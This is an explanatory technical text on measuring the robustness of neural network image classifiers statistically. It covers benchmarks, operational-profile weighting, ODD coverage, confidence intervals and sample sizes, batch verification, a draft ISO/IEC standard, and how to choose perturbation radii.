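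*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet. It ranks networks by how well they withstand four attacks in sequence, each run only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the tested images. Since every network faces the same kind of test, the ranking is informative about the networks. However, the top score is slightly inflated, because the best of more than 120 evaluations likely benefited from some luck with these particular images.

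RobustBench has a separate ranking for common image corruptions, which can occur without an attacker. It scores models by their accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over all types and severities of corruption. This average gives each type the same weight, however common it is in deployment. RobustBench also provides a breakdown by type and severity, which is more useful to someone who expects mainly one type of corruption.

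The verification competition VNN-COMP is instead meant to compare verifiers. Ladner and colleagues explain that each instance consists of a property to verify, a network and a time limit. The teams that propose a benchmark set its time limits, which may total up to six hours, enough for 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Tool developers then vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers in the 2025 edition also had to finalize their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. This prevents them from tuning a tool to particular images but does not make the images representative of any deployment.

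A tool earns as many points for a counterexample as for a proof, so the share of instances it solves doesn't measure the share that are robust. Suppose a benchmark has 100 images, and a tool proves robustness at 40, finds counterexamples for 50 and times out on 10. It has solved 90% of the instances, but its certified share is 40%, and the robust share of these images cannot exceed 50%. One benchmark may also mix several radii, and some benchmarks test safety properties other than robustness. The published scores are even further from a robust share, because the organizers scale them so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, even if it solved only a few instances.

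### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

Day and night are only two groups, and robustness can vary a great deal within each. Zhao and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues in an extended version of the work, apply the same weighting to very small regions of the input space. They estimate the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, taking into account the inputs around each recorded one. Their demonstration uses a challenge dataset from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The method has four steps:

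1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true class. From the distances between points of different classes, they estimated that a side of 0.004 was small enough, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often an input will fall in each cell. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps up. The height of the sum at the center of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates its probability.
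3. Draw random points in each cell and estimate the proportion that the network misclassifies. Recorded points in the cell supply the true class. A cell with recorded points from different classes counts as failing completely.
4. Multiply each cell's proportion of errors by its probability and add the results.

The last step is the formula

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where m is the number of cells, Opᵢ is the probability of cell i, λᵢ is the proportion of misclassified inputs in it, and λ is the resulting probability of error. With equal weights for all cells, the estimate for the Siemens dataset was 0.30%. Weighting by use raised it to 0.49%, because the network's errors lie near the decision boundary in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. On a second dataset, with inputs spread more evenly, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.80% and 0.83%.

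To estimate the robust share, an evaluator can keep the weights and replace each cell's error rate with the proportion of its inputs that are not locally robust. The usual certified share is a simplified form of this calculation. Zhao and colleagues call averaging local results over a test set a "naive" version of their method. This version requires the test set to match the inputs in operation.

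The method is weak in cells without recorded data, where it treats the class the network predicts most often as the true class. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a network with regions of very poor performance. They suggest finding such regions and paying people to label inputs there. This problem does not affect the robust share, which is calculated without the true class.

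#### Why the cells become unmanageable

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Even if each pixel's range is split only in two, images of 28 by 28 pixels need 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, and no computer could check every cell. A dataset of tens of thousands of images leaves practically all of the cells empty, so it can't be used to estimate their probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They used 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided the compressed space into cells, and checked only the most probable ones, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Weighting cells by how often they occur in use, instead of equally, lowered the estimated error from 10.7% to 3.7% for the digits but only from 23.8%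 to 23.4% for CIFAR-10.

Leaving out the improbable cells is safe if the evaluator counts them as failures. When the checked cells contain 99% of the probability, this adds at most one percentage point to the estimated probability of failure. The compressed space only helps estimate how common an image is. Perturbations change the original pixels, so robustness has to be checked in pixel space. Zhao and colleagues note that compression does not reduce the number of regions to evaluate.

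Dong and colleagues used a random selection of images from the compressed dataset instead of the most probable cells. They reconstructed each image, estimated robustness in a ball around it, and weighted the result by the estimated density. For the digits, the weights were so uneven that the variance of the estimate oscillated and the upper bound on the error remained loose.

The weights may also be wrong. If the dataset already reflects the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume for their basic method, it contains more of the common kinds of images, so weighting a random selection by density counts their frequency twice. Suppose 80% of the images were taken during the day, and day and night images take up equally large parts of the compressed space. The density is then four times as high for day images, and weighting by it raises their influence from 80% to 94%. The network in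 the earlier example would score 88% instead of its true 84%. An evaluator with a random sample from the operational profile should use the plain average.

Zhao and colleagues report that estimating the profile accurately and sampling small regions in high dimensions without bias both remain difficult. For image classifiers, dividing the inputs into a few groups and weighting each by its frequency is less precise than using a full profile, but the weights are easier to estimate and check.

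### Covering the operational design domain

A random sample can represent deployment well and still miss a dangerous condition. If 0.1% of inputs have the condition, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Aviation regulators therefore also ask for coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the machine-learning part of a system must work as expected. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that the car industry uses ODD for the conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain. EASA's ODD has to include the ranges and distributions of the relevant parameters, and developers use it to check whether their data is complete and representative.

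Completeness and representativeness require different samples. A complete test set has examples of every condition in the ODD, including rare ones, while a representative one has each condition in its proper proportion. EASA's guidance calls for coverage of the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but doesn't specify how to demonstrate it. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace, investigated formal methods as evidence of robustness for a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment, and found that the tools still need to scale better. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project checked completeness by combining mission patterns with operating environments and inspecting the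 distribution of examples by eye.

Stefani and colleagues propose a numerical check of test coverage. They divide the range of each parameter into intervals and call each combination of intervals a bin. They exclude bins that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. Coverage is the proportion of the remaining bins that contain at least one test, and it must reach 100%. The analysis also lists the empty bins so developers can create tests for them.

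They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. They took the tests from 1.97 million records of earlier simulations:

| Stage | Number of bins |
|---|---|
| All combinations of the five variables | 55,296,000 |
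| Previous advice ignored, other aircraft in level flight | 192,000 |
| Only encounters that can still lead to a conflict | 76,416 |
| Of these, bins with at least one record | 2,001 |

The last reduction excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart or are already too far apart to conflict. With ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close a gap of at most 533 feet. A conflict means coming within 100 feet, so encounters with a separation of more than 633 feet are excluded. The 1.97 million records covered only 2.6% of the relevant bins. The earlier simulations weren't designed for coverage, so this doesn't reflect badly on the system, but it shows that a very large number of tests can leave most of an ODD untested.

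Most of the reduction came from the second row of the table, where Stefani and colleagues fixed the vertical speed of the other aircraft and merged all previous advice into one bin. Covering all 76,416 bins would therefore still leave out encounters in which the other aircraft is climbing or descending. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and have not yet demonstrated the method on an ODD with many more parameters.

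Testing an input in every bin does not guarantee robustness throughout each bin. Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage shows where a system has been tested, and that the system may still behave incorrectly there. Certifying one input per bin is not enough either, because the certificate covers only the ball of radius ε around that input, which may be much smaller than the bin. With few parameters, a verifier may be able to prove the property for the whole bin, but this is usually infeasible for images.

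The share of bins that pass does not measure the share of deployment inputs that are robust either, because it weights rare and common encounters equally. Stefani and colleagues recognize that equal weights can direct testing effort toward improbable conditions, and they contrast their approach with methods that sample according to the operational profile.

An evaluator can combine the two by using the bins as groups for stratified sampling. Each bin gets at least one random check, which meets the coverage requirement, and bins that are common in operation get more. Weighting each bin's certified share by the bin's probability in operation then gives an estimate for the population. The evaluator should also report any bins where checks failed, since a dangerous but rare condition has little effect on the weighted total.

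## How many inputs to check

Even a well-drawn sample can misrepresent its population by chance. The sample size determines how large this error is likely to be. Suppose that, before sampling, the evaluator fixes the population, the radius ε, the verifier with its time limit, and the rule that an undecided input counts as not certified. Each randomly drawn input then has the same probability p of receiving a certificate. If the draws are independent, the number of certificates among n inputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

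Here, p is the share of the population that the verifier would certify. If the certificates are valid, a lower limit on p is also a lower limit on the robust share. An upper limit on the robust share has to come from the number of counterexamples.

### The interval around a certified share

Suppose the verifier certifies k of n inputs. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p that are reasonably compatible with this count. At its lower limit, a result of k or more certificates would have a probability of only α/2. At its upper limit, a result of k or fewer would have that probability. Both limits are quantiles of the beta distribution, which spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute:

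lower limit = B(α/2; k, n−k+1), upper limit = B(1−α/2; k+1, n−k).

Here B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta-distributed quantity with parameters a and b falls with probability q. If the verifier certifies 300 of 500 inputs (60%), the 95% interval runs from 55.6% to 64.3%, about 4 points either way. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many inputs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that an interval of plus or minus one point requires 9,701 samples in the worst case, when p is near one half.

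A claim that at least a share 1−σ of inputs is robust needs only the lower limit. The evaluator can then use α in place of α/2, which raises the lower limit in the example from 55.6% to 56.3%. In the earlier example with 700 certificates for 1,000 inputs, the same calculation lets the evaluator claim with 95% confidence that the network classifies at least 67.5% of the population correctly and robustly, if the inputs are a random sample. Certificates from randomized smoothing can themselves be false. If the chance of at least one false certificate is 0.1%, the confidence falls to 94.9%.

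Textbooks often teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, based on the normal distribution. For 300 certificates out of 500 it gives almost the same answer, but for 100 out of 100 its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the sample proved every input passes. Budde and colleagues work on statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by simulating a system many times. They call the Wald interval and several of its refinements unsound because, for some values of p, they miss the true value more often than the stated α. They recommend Clopper–Pearson, whose error rate never exceeds α.

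### When every input passes

For a perfect score, the calculation needs only logarithms. Suppose the true share is 1−σ. One random input then passes with probability 1−σ, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1−σ)ⁿ. If the true share is lower, a perfect score is even less likely. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a network at α or below, the evaluator needs

(1−σ)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln α / ln(1−σ).

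The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1−σ) is negative. At 95% confidence, ln α is −2.996. A claim of 95% (σ = 0.05) requires 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4 inputs, which rounds up to 59. A claim of 99% requires 299 inputs, and 99.9% requires 2,995. For small σ, n is close to 3/σ, so each additional nine in the claim requires about ten times as many inputs.

Solving for the share instead gives 1−σ = α^(1/n), the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for k = n. If all 100 inputs checked are locally robust, the result therefore supports a claim of 97.0%. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will show a lower limit of 96.4%, because it uses half of α for the upper limit.

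Engineers have long used the formula for physical products. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) describes the usual requirement for these components as 95% confidence in 90% reliability, which means testing 29 parts with no fractures, or 46 if the plan allows one.

Allowing some failures is also useful because a zero-failure test rejects many good networks. If 99% of a network's inputs would receive a certificate, the network has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks in a test for a 95% share. The next table gives the sample size for each permitted number of failures at 95% confidence, counting any input without a certificate as a failure.

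| Failures allowed | Inputs for a 95% claim | Inputs for a 99% claim | Chance that a network with a 99% share passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 98% |

All the tests in a column protect equally well against accepting a bad network. The larger tests are less likely to reject a good network, but the evaluator has to choose a row before checking any inputs.

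### Three mistakes that invalidate these figures

**Dependent inputs.** The formulas assume independent draws. In the earlier case of 1,000 video frames from ten drives, suppose each drive supplied 100 frames and every frame passes. With n = 1,000, the formula supports a claim of 99.7%. But if the frames of a drive always pass or fail together, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, which support a claim of 74%. Real data usually lie in between. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same drive. Even at ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 frames are equivalent to only about 92 independent ones.

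Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes a false robustness claim more likely. A network might fall just short of ten criteria, each a pair of a radius and a required share. If the evaluator tests each criterion on a separate sample sized by the zero-failure formula, the network has nearly a 5% chance of a perfect score on each, and about a 40% chance of at least one. An evaluator who reports only a criterion with a perfect score, and claims "95% confidence", ignores that 40% chance. With one shared sample the chance is smaller, but it can still exceed 5%. The same error arises when the evaluator tries several distance measures, classes or versions of a network and reports only the best result.

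*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already calibrated a system to pass the zero-failure test. If they used the test inputs to do this, the formula no longer gives the correct probability of a perfect score. The evaluator therefore needs inputs that played no part in training or tuning.

Extending the check after a failure makes a false pass more likely. Suppose an evaluator plans to check 59 inputs, finds one failure and continues to 93, where the table allows one. If the network's true share of locally robust inputs is just below 95%, its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. If the evaluator is also willing to continue to 124 and then 153 inputs, the probability reaches 10.6%, more than twice the stated error rate.

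It is also a mistake to recompute the interval after every input and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that this is unsound, even with the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the interval's width depends on the results so far. The procedure is nevertheless common, and only two of the ten tools in their survey that let the user specify a precision used a proven method by default.

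An evaluator can check fewer inputs by sampling in two steps. The first step is a pilot that uses part of α to estimate p roughly. That estimate determines the size of a new sample, which uses the rest of α. Suppose the goal is plus or minus one percentage point at 95% confidence, so α is 5%, and 450 of 500 pilot inputs pass. If the pilot uses 1 percentage point of α, it puts p at 86% or more. With the remaining 4 points, the second sample needs about 5,200 inputs, so the total is about 5,700 instead of 9,701. An evaluator can also plan several stages. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) derives a stopping rule from Clopper–Pearson limits at each planned stage, with an adjusted error probability.

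### A band for the whole curve over radii

An evaluator can find the critical radius of each input and plot the share of inputs that are robust at each radius, instead of fixing one radius. The curve starts near 100% and falls as the radius grows. If each point has a separate 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true share exceeds 5%, so these intervals are not enough for a reader who picks a point after seeing the curve.

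The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a band that contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1−α. The band extends above and below the measured curve by

Δ = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

For 500 inputs at 95% confidence, Δ is 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single radius. For 10,000 inputs, it is 1.4 points. A band of plus or minus one point requires 18,445 inputs, about 1.9 times the 9,701 needed for a single radius.

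Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990, as Reeve (2024) recounts in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*. Reeve proves the one-sided version without Massart's mild restriction on the failure probability. This version is enough for an "at least" claim, and it replaces ln(2/α) with ln(1/α). With 1,000 inputs, the one-sided margin is 3.9 points. If the curve shows 84% at some radius, the evaluator can claim at least 80.1% there, even after choosing the radius from the plot. An evaluator who fixed that radius beforehand could claim at least 82.0%.

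Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* that all bounds derived from the band hold at once, without dividing α among them. A report can therefore give bounds on the robust share at any number of radii and on the average critical radius. If the verifier supplies only a certified radius for each input, the band's lower edge is still a valid bound on the robust share, but its upper edge is not.

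The band has the same width everywhere, so it is wider than necessary where the curve is close to 100%. An evaluator who needs only ten radii can fix them in advance and use a Clopper–Pearson interval with α/10 at each. With 1,000 inputs, these intervals extend about 4.4 points either way near a share of 50%, slightly more than the band's 4.3, but only about 2 points near 95%. Reeve also derives a band that narrows towards the ends, but with an additional logarithmic factor.

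If the required share is fixed and only the radius is still to be chosen, the evaluator can instead use an interval for the robustness margin. If the evaluator is free to choose the model-confidence threshold κ, the sample size needs to be valid for all thresholds at once. The DKW band does not correct for dependent inputs or for stopping early.

### Running a cheap attack first

Complete verification can take minutes or hours per input, while an attack may take seconds. The evaluator can therefore attack every input in the sample first and run the verifier only on those for which the attack finds no counterexample. Skipping the others doesn't change the number of certificates, because the verifier could not have certified an input with a genuine counterexample.

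The denominator must also stay equal to the number of inputs originally sampled. Suppose an attack breaks 150 of 500 inputs and the verifier certifies 300 of the remaining 350. The certified share is 300/500 = 60%, and the interval given earlier applies. Dividing by 350 would give 85.7%, the certified share among inputs that survived the attack. Replacing the 150 broken inputs with new ones until 500 survive would introduce the same bias.

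The evaluator should confirm each counterexample by running the network on it and checking that it lies within ε of the original input. For a smoothed classifier, the counterexample must change the majority class under noise.

### Verifying only some of the survivors

When too many inputs survive for the verifier to check them all, two-phase sampling can help. In the first phase, the evaluator draws a large random sample and runs checks that need little compute on all of it. In the second, the evaluator runs the compute-intensive verifier on only a random selection, knowing each input's probability of being selected.

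For example, an evaluator draws 10,000 inputs and runs an attack and a fast incomplete verifier on each. These leave 2,000 inputs undecided, of which the evaluator selects 400 at random for a complete verifier:

| Result of the cheap checks | Inputs | Sent to the complete verifier | Certificates | Weighted certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
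| Undecided | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 160 / 0.2 = 800 |

Each of the 400 inputs was selected with probability 0.2, so it represents five undecided inputs. The estimated certified share is 6,800/10,000 = 68%. Without weights, the evaluator would get 6,160/8,400 = 73.3%, which is too high because the hard inputs would count too little.

In general, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the size of the first sample and the sum runs over all inputs with a final result. For input i, yᵢ is 1 if it has a certificate and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that it would get a final check. For inputs that the cheap checks settled, πᵢ is 1. The probabilities may differ between inputs. A certificate counts 2.5 times if the selection probability was 0.4, and ten times if it was 0.1. An input with no chance of selection has to count as not certified. If the evaluator simply verifies the easiest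 inputs until the money runs out, nobody knows the probabilities and no weighting can repair the estimate.

In the example, the usual approximation puts the 95% margin at about 1.3 points. Running the complete verifier on 400 inputs from the whole population would have taken the same number of slow runs but left a margin of about 4.6 points. The weighted count is not binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply to it directly. To get a guaranteed lower limit, the evaluator does two calculations, each with half of α. From 160 certificates among 400, the evaluator first infers that the verifier would certify at least about 703 (35%) of the 2,000 undecided inputs. The evaluator then enters 6,703 certificates out of 10,000 in the one-sided formula, which gives a lower limit of 66.1%.

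### Verifying inputs in batches

Verifiers usually check each input separately, even when the network processes many of them in nearly the same way. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, present BaVerLy, a complete verifier that verifies several inputs together. It groups inputs of the same class that activate similar neurons, analyzes the ball around each one separately up to an intermediate layer, and analyzes the group jointly through the remaining layers. A successful joint proof certifies every input in the group. Otherwise, the solver identifies one input that may not be robust, and BaVerLy checks that input separately and continues with the rest. It learns during the run which group sizes save the most time.

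Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, the complete verifier it is built on, using small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average and 4.1 times as fast at best, reducing one run from 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, which mix the classes, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. Larger sets help because they contain more similar images. Both tools determine whether each input is robust, so batching changes the running time but not the count. The inputs also remain independent if the evaluator draws the sample at random before grouping it.

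The time per image still limits the claim. For one digit network with 5,704 ReLU neurons, BaVerLy took 11.96 hours for 100 images and MIPVerify 31.98. At those rates, on the same machine, the sample sizes from this section would take:

| Inputs | Purpose | MIPVerify | BaVerLy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 99% claim, no failures | 4 days | 1.5 days |
| 2,995 | 99.9% claim, no failures | 40 days | 15 days |
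| 18,445 | Band of ±1 point | 246 days | 92 days |

The last row is optimistic because these times are for one radius, and a full curve requires the critical radius of every input. The work can be split across several machines, since each batch is a separate problem.

A complete verifier can determine whether each checked image is robust, but the share of robust images in the population remains uncertain. On another digit network, BaVerLy proved robustness for 69 of the 88 images that the network classified correctly, or 78%. If these 88 images had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the population share would still have run from 68% to 86%.

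### What the draft ISO/IEC standard asks for

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a draft standard on statistical methods that accompanies the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods. It is dated 8 December 2025 and may still change. BSI, the British standards body, issued the same text for comment on 2 February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

The draft addresses the second of the three mistakes. It requires organizations to set the threshold before the assessment and justify it in the documentation. They should set it when they first specify the system, or else during development, based on a baseline evaluation. The datasets must represent the intended domain of use, and the organization must record how it selected or generated them. The content of the test data should be as independent of the training data as practical. If the organization divides the domain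 into parts, each part must meet its own threshold. After deployment, the organization must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment, more often where the risk is higher.

In a targeted robustness test, a system counts as robust if the percentage of test instances that fail is below the threshold. The draft sets no minimum sample size and does not require a confidence interval for the failure rate. With a threshold of 5%, a network with one failure in 30 instances (3.3%) would pass. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the network is robust on at least 85% of the population, and a network that fails on 10% of the population would pass 18% of 30-instance tests. An evaluator can avoid this problem and still satisfy the draft by comparing the threshold with the upper confidence limit of the failure rate instead of the measured rate.

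## Choosing the perturbation radius

If a network is locally robust at an input for one radius, it is also robust there for every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The share of robust inputs therefore never rises as ε grows. At each ε, it equals the proportion of inputs whose critical radius is at least ε. A single reported percentage gives this share for only one value of ε.

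The ranking of two networks can depend on the point. Suppose network A has a critical radius of 0.05 at every input, while network B has 0.02 at half its inputs and 0.20 at the rest:

| Radius ε | Robust share of A | Robust share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

The mean critical radius is 0.05 for A and 0.11 for B, which favors B. This mean equals the area under the curve, so very robust inputs can make up for fragile ones. If no change in deployment exceeds 0.04, however, B's large radii are of no use and A is the better network. (An evaluator who fixes a required share above 50% and reads off the radius gets 0.05 for A and 0.02 for B.)

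Bosman and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two of their digit classifiers. At ε = 0.012, one was robust at 100% of the training images it classified correctly and the other at 93%. At 0.04, the first had fallen to 49% and the second only to 66%. The order still reverses if misclassified images count as failures, with figures of about 99% and 86% at the smaller radius and 49% and 61% at the larger one. In another pair, the same network was ahead at every radius.

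### Where radii come from

Many papers take ε from earlier papers. For handwritten digits, Bosman and colleagues describe 0.012 as widely used, but they train their own networks against perturbations of 0.2 and 0.3. For CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs, they use 8/255. A conventional radius lets readers compare a new network or verifier with published ones, but it doesn't indicate what changes a product will encounter. For digits, the conventional values also differ by up to a factor of 25.

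An engineer can choose the radius by measuring sensor noise. Suppose a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise to each of the 3,072 color values of a small photograph, with a standard deviation of one brightness step out of 255. An ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of about 4.7/255 to contain the noise in 99% of photographs, and an ℓ2 ball needs about 57/255. The engineer can justify either radius with the camera's specification or repeated pictures of the same scene. Checking robustness over the whole ball is stricter than the noise requires, because the ball also contains patterns that random noise almost never produces.

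When features have different units, such as age and blood pressure, a single ε in raw units makes little sense. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise for each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation in the data and leave categories such as gender unchanged. They plot the network's error as the noise increases in steps of 0.01 standard deviations. An evaluator can scale the radius of a local check in the same way, although these plots show average error under random noise and contain no certificates. A feature's spread is no substitute for its measurement error, since blood pressure, for example, may vary by 20 units between patients when the device is accurate to within 3.

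A third justification is that a person would not notice the change and would give both inputs the same label. Evidence for this has to come from showing people the worst perturbations in the ball for the kind of input in question, because random noise is too easy a test. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch with two perturbations of the same ℓ2 size, 19. One is random noise, which viewers can hardly see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple.

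For security, the radius should reflect what an attacker can change. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels by a large amount, so a limit on the number of changed pixels fits better than a small ℓ∞ radius. Someone who can edit the image file may have no limit, unless a person or another program inspects the file. The evaluator therefore has to describe the attacker's access and any inspection before deriving a radius. If several of these justifications apply, the radius has to be large enough for each, provided the true label stays the same.

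### Perturbations that change the true label

If ε is too large, the ball around an input contains inputs that belong to another class, and a network that keeps the same answer throughout the ball is wrong on those inputs. In an extreme case, where pixel intensities lie between 0 and 1 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform gray image whose pixels are all 0.5. The network must then assign every locally robust input the same class as that gray image, so with ten equally frequent classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

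Tramèr and colleagues showed that people change their minds about handwritten digits at smaller radii. For 100 random test digits, a program looked for the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

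| Radius ε (ℓ∞) | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the ball may contain an image of another class even if an attempt to find one fails. All the people gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

One network in the experiment had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The certificates are mathematically correct, but they guarantee an answer that people consider wrong. If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, at least 88 + 87 − 100 = 75% of test images are certified at ε = 0.4 even though an image of another class lies within that radius.

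Training for robustness made this problem worse. When alterations at radius 0.3 changed the label people gave, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist attacks at 0.3 never did. Across a series of networks, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. A high share of robust inputs at a large radius can therefore be a sign that the network is insensitive to differences that matter.

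No simple distance measure avoids the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs closer to others of their class than to inputs of other classes is as hard as the classification task. The safe radius also differs between inputs, since some threes look almost like fives.

For photographs, the paper cites earlier findings instead of reporting a new experiment. A perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labelers, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The usual 8/255 is well below these values, but that does not prove it is safe for every photograph.

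Researchers still use large radii for digits. Bosman and colleagues trained one classifier against perturbations of 0.3, and the average critical radius of its correctly classified test images rose to 0.29. Some of that gain may be robustness to perturbations that change which digit a person sees.

Before fixing ε, an evaluator can try to change the true label of randomly drawn inputs within the proposed radius, then ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the results. If one attempt on each of 59 inputs leaves every label unchanged, the formula for zero failures, with a changed label counted as a failure, gives 95% confidence that this way of altering inputs works on at most 5% of the population. Someone more skilled at altering inputs might succeed more often.

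### Measuring the critical radius of each input

Bosman and colleagues argue for measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius, instead of robust accuracy at one radius, for three reasons. With a single radius, someone has to specify an acceptable perturbation in advance and may not know enough to do so. Robust accuracy at that radius also doesn't show how large a change each input tolerates. And two networks with similar robust accuracy may differ greatly, if most inputs of one barely withstand ε and most inputs of the other withstand far more. The curve solves the second and third problems but only postpones the first, because whoever approves the network still has to decide which part of the curve matters.

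To find a critical radius, Bosman and colleagues consider 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, in steps of 0.002. Ordinary binary search would run the verifier at the middle value, discard the half of the range that the result settles, and repeat, so one slow run would delay every later one. They instead run the verifier at several radii in parallel. If it is running at 0.13 and 0.27, for example, a proof of robustness at 0.27 also covers 0.13, and a counterexample at 0.13 also applies at 0.27. The search can then cancel the redundant run and start another in the remaining range.

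Two parallel runs reduced the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used 25% more processor time. Eight runs took 4,433 seconds but used more than two and a half times the processor time of a single run. Sixteen were slower than eight because each run had less memory. All settings found the same radii. Even with two parallel runs, the 2,301 network-image pairs took 4,283 hours, or almost two hours per pair.

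### The shape of the curve

For 11 of the 12 digit classifiers, the measured radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The robust share among correctly classified inputs would then be

share at ε = 1 − Φ((ln ε − m) / s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms and Φ is the normal distribution function. If this held in general, an evaluator could estimate the two numbers from a modest sample and calculate the share at any radius. Bosman and colleagues suggest that it could make checking a large number of inputs unnecessary.

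The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the log-normal curve, but that is too little evidence to confirm it. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the measured curve and the theoretical one. With 95 images, the gap has to reach about 14 percentage points before the test rejects the log-normal curve at the usual 5% level. If the curve was fitted to the same images, the test is even less likely to reject it.

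The log-normal fit also matters most at the smallest radii, where the test is least sensitive. The radii of one of the 11 classifiers had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values puts fewer than one input in a million below 0.005, but the smallest radius among the 95 images was 0.003. Unless a timeout lowered that value, the formula greatly underestimates how many inputs are fragile, and a claim that 99% of inputs are robust depends on that number.

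When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further images for five of the networks, the curves looked much the same, but the test no longer supported the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the radii can take only certain values. The test also becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, and at 400 images a gap of about 7 points is enough to reject the fit. The log-normal curve may be an approximation that is off by several points.

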